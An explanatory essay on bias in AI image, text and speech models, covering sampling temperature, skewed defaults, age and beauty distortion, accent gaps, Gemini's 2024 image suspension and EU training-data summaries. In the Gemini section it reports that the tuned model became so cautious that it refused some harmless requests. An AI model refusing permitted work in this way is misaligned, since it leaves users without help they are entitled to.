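Tests of recent models still find that they serve some groups worse than others and portray some groups in a skewed way. Few of these tests can trace a fault to the training data, because developers make many other choices that affect a model's answers, and the largest developers publish little about their data.

### Between the dataset and the answer

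A model starts by learning frequencies. Suppose, as before, that women make up 25% of the doctors in a dataset. In a sentence about a doctor, a language model might then give "she" a probability of 25% and "he" 75%. If the program picks words in those proportions, it reproduces the skew. Many systems instead make likely words even likelier, using a setting called temperature, $T$, which turns each probability $p_i$ into

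$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If a model correctly learns that "she" appears 25% of the time in its data, it will also write "she" 25% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, the share falls to about 17%, and at 0.3 it falls to 2.5%, so lower temperatures exaggerate the imbalance in the data.

Girrbach and colleagues found that image generators from 2022 fairly closely follow how often words appear with men or women in the training data. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words they tested appeared with people who weren't White.

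A model tends to fall back on the typical case when it has few examples. The English-only model that mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower did this, and a language model does something similar, in a way, when it invents a plausible birthday for somebody who rarely appears in its training data. Models can also fall back on the typical case when a request leaves details open. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes 3,200 pictures that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced for requests such as "a person" and "someone". Software classified 96% of the people as White. Google's model drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 71% of the time. OpenAI's model also drew men for 99% of requests for "a human being" but women for 72.5% of requests for "someone". Face-analysis software makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain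 differences this large.

Simple copying of the web doesn't easily explain Google's result. Girrbach and colleagues' software labelled about 42% of the people in LAION-400M, a web collection, as men and 35% as women. A generator that copied a similar collection would therefore draw slightly more men than women. Either Google's data is very different or a later step changed the result.

Developers may later train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. *Bias of AI-generated content* compared news articles written by language models with real counterparts from the *New York Times* and Reuters. The proportions of male and female words among gendered words differed from those in the real articles by an average of 16.9 percentage points for GPT-3 and 15.4 for ChatGPT, a model of the same size. The researchers credit the improvement to training on human ratings, but it is small, and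 the margins of error slightly overlap.

A developer can also change the request instead of the model. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites "a doctor" as "a doctor with light skin", "a doctor with medium skin" and "a doctor with dark skin", then sends each version to Stable Diffusion. The user sees doctors with a range of skin tones, although the image generator and its training data are unchanged. If a company hides the rewriting, an outsider studying the pictures can easily mistake its effect for something the model learned.

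### Women's ages on the web and in generated résumés

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) looked for the same skew in web pictures, web text and a chatbot's answers. They took 3,495 words for kinds of people from WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, and collected the top 100 Google Images results for each. Three people judged the age and gender of each face, and on average the women looked younger than the men. The judges' stereotypes can't fully explain this, because the difference also appeared among celebrities whose birth dates are public. In pictures from IMDb, a film database, women were 6.5 years younger than men.

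According to the US census, working women and men don't differ systematically in age. To compare more closely, the researchers matched 867 of the words to occupations in official statistics, which give the ages of men and women only for five broad industries. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every year examined, but in Google's pictures of those industries, men were older.

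This comparison is rough because the researchers averaged the pictures over occupations, so a rare occupation counted as much as a common one, whereas the census counts workers. Some of the difference may therefore come from the choice of occupations. The celebrity data doesn't have this problem, but celebrities aren't a representative sample of the workforce.

The same association between men and old age appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on web pages, words more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models, including GPT-4, showed similar patterns.

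For the résumé experiment, researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in mid-2024. They chose 16 women's names and 16 men's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. They asked the model for 20 résumés for each name in each of 54 occupations, 34,560 in all. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

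The researchers then asked the model to score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. But the estimated benefit was only about 0.04 points per year of age, so being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by less than a tenth of a point. Young women scored higher than young men. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the model makes assumptions about women's ages than that these assumptions would keep many women from getting a job.

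Guilbeault and colleagues observed only GPT-4o mini's output and did not establish the cause. The match between web content and résumés suggests that the training data may be the cause, but they had no access to that data and couldn't retrain the model on a different mix. The model is also more than two years old.

### Faces from 27 image generators

Tests with FHIBE exposed stereotypes in two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2. The broadest test of current image generators is in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, by Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026). They tested 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Their prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with two terms for sex and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. They compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs, using software that predicts how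 attractive people will find a face. They also asked 550 Americans to rate 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7.

The raters gave photographs of real people an average of 3.1 for attractiveness. Faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged 0.3 to 2.1 points higher. Generated teachers and shop workers are therefore better-looking than real people, whatever group the request names.

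The software also scored faces requested as White higher than faces requested as Black or Nigerian, on both main measures and for all 27 generators. Software of this kind may itself favour White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran it on the photographs. The gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.38 on the other in the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated faces. The software's own bias therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

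The software was less reliable for tracking progress. It measured a shrinking gap between generated faces and photographs from Midjourney v6 to v8, but in human ratings the gap grew from 1.0 to 1.6 points. A company that tested new versions only with such software could believe it had reduced a distortion when its users found it worse.

This study doesn't trace the fault to training data either. A new release may change the data, filters, tuning and model design at once. Tuning on users' preferences is an obvious possible cause because it rewards pictures that people like. Another is the software that developers use to pick attractive training images. According to research that Alvero and colleagues cite, this software scores pictures of some groups higher than others. The many advertisements and retouched portraits on the web could have a similar effect.

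### Languages, accents and impaired speech

For languages, Han and colleagues came closest to locating a fault in their caption experiment on two models from 2025, but they did not link the fault to particular training examples.

Speech recognition has a longer record of tests. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including OpenAI's Whisper, Google's Chirp-3 and Meta's Omnilingual, on eight sets of recordings of English in different accents. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number spoken. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

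The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, it widened again in the four latest releases, and the gap for Omnilingual, released in November 2025, was back at the historical average.

Metzger and colleagues conclude that developers can't count on larger, newer models to close the gap. That warning is reasonable, but the results don't show that the gap has stayed the same. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a moderate improvement. In the worst reversal, errors on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS. Part of the explanation is that Meta built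 MMS to cover more than a thousand languages and didn't expect it to beat Whisper at English.

The study examines systems' outputs and looks for a cause in how developers test them. Developers reported 61 evaluations on English benchmarks, and only 12 took any account of accent diversity. A new system can therefore get much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing. This could explain why faults persist across releases, though it doesn't show what training data caused them.

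Tests can also omit people by accident. *CANDOR* (2026) presents a multilingual collection of dysarthric speech, which is unclear because a person has trouble controlling the muscles used to speak. Before the team corrected its testing software, a fault had dropped the real recordings in eight languages and left only computer-altered versions of healthy voices. In Mandarin, the only language with usable results for both kinds of speech, a recogniser built on Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR got 4.7% of characters wrong on the artificial speech and 33.7% wrong on the real speech. The team had also used artificial speech in training, so the result is a warning to developers who hope to fill gaps in a dataset with generated examples. But this wasn't a controlled test of the training data, and the real speakers may simply have been harder to understand.

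Adding information about the speaker may not help much. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that every model tested on 11,218 recordings lost the most accuracy between the second and third levels of severity. Further training with information about the speaker's impairment let a model recover 17% of the words it had missed through consonant errors and 20% of those missed through vowel errors. In one model, Voxtral-Small, new mistakes cancelled out the gain.

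### The Gemini suspension

Google's Gemini app is the best-known case in which a correction after training produced a new misrepresentation. In February 2024, Google added a feature that could generate images of people, then suspended it about three weeks later. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" over misleading pictures of historical figures. The app had also generated images of people of colour as Nazi soldiers, and *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) uses this example to argue that over-representation can distort too.

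In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators. He wrote that a user who asked for football players or someone walking a dog would probably want to see a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

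Google's tuning handled requests for a dog walker and for a German soldier of 1943 in the same way, by varying the people shown. That variety is plausible for dog walkers in most big cities but false for the soldiers. In its account, Google didn't attribute the false pictures to faulty training data, and better data might not have prevented them, because the tuning applied a correction without regard to the setting.

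### What should the pictures match?

Critics of Gemini and critics of default Whiteness both complain of misrepresentation, but they may be comparing the pictures with different targets. Suppose again that 40% of doctors are women, but only 25% of the doctors in a dataset are. A generator that draws 40% of its doctors as women matches the real world. It draws too many women by 15 percentage points if the target is the dataset, and too few by 10 if the target is an equal split.

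The best reason to match the world as it is comes from an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues. They asked Americans to find pictures of occupations on Google and then estimate the average age of people in each occupation. Participants who had chosen a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had chosen a picture of a man. If pictures change what people believe, accurate proportions should mislead them less. But, as with reweighting, the developer has to choose a population and find reliable figures for it.

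A developer who matches the world as recorded doesn't have to decide what society ought to look like, and anyone with the dataset can check the result. For a historical scene, photographs and documents are also the best evidence available. But the record depends on who was online, who took the photographs and which pages a filter kept, so leaving it unchanged also favours some people.

The case for an equal spread is strongest when a user asks for one picture of an unspecified person. A single picture can't reflect the proportions of a population, and if the generator always draws the most common kind of person, it never shows anyone else. Google also had users all over the world, so no single country's statistics would suit them all. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* cites research finding that seeing role models who break a stereotype increased people's motivation and confidence.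 It also warns of "diversity washing", in which images make an organisation or profession look more inclusive than it is.

Better measurement doesn't settle the dispute. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes a score based on the worst mismatch across a list of groups. In simplified form, if $\hat p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the generated pictures and $q_g$ is its share of the target, the score is

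$$\max_g\left|\hat p_g-q_g\right|.$$

Someone still has to supply the list of groups and the values of $q_g$. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* leaves this to the user, who can choose an equal spread, a region's statistics or another mix. But the developer has to set a default, and many users will never change it. It makes more sense to choose a target for each kind of request than to use one for all of them. A picture of a wartime army should follow the historical evidence, and an illustration of today's workforce should follow the census. For "a person", no evidence can determine the target, so the developer should state which default it has chosen.

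### Undisclosed data and the EU's summaries

If a generator draws 90% of doctors as men, its training pictures may have had the same skew, it may have exaggerated a milder one, or it may have started with balanced data and picked up the skew in later training. The finished pictures could look the same in all three cases. Girrbach and colleagues could work out how much of the skew the data explains because LAION-400M is public. For the most widely used commercial models, outsiders have neither the dataset nor a copy of the model from before its later training.

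OpenAI described GPT-5's training data only very briefly when it released the model in August 2025, and Google did the same with Gemini 3 that November, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a fuller summary of their training content, and regulators have been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that one purpose of the summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data.

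The required details are too coarse for that. To protect trade secrets, the Commission lets developers withhold the exact mix of sources and report the amount of text, images and other material in three broad bands. Maynard compared the summaries of 11 models in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found that the top band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, included both GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, a small open model. The summaries do reveal some differences. For example, OpenAI and Meta report training on data from their users, while the makers of SmolLM3 report that they did not. But a developer only has to state whether it used a kind of source, not how much of it, and nobody outside the company checks the answer.

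Many developers don't provide even the required details. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, grades the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the main ones. Most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so a researcher can't look up which pages a model learned from.

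By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, listed 80 summaries of models' training content. AIAL gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A and an A+. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers all later releases of that model, so an outsider can't use it to check whether a change in the model's answers followed a change in its data. AIAL could find no summary for another 46 models that it believes need one, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the model that drew women 94% of the time.
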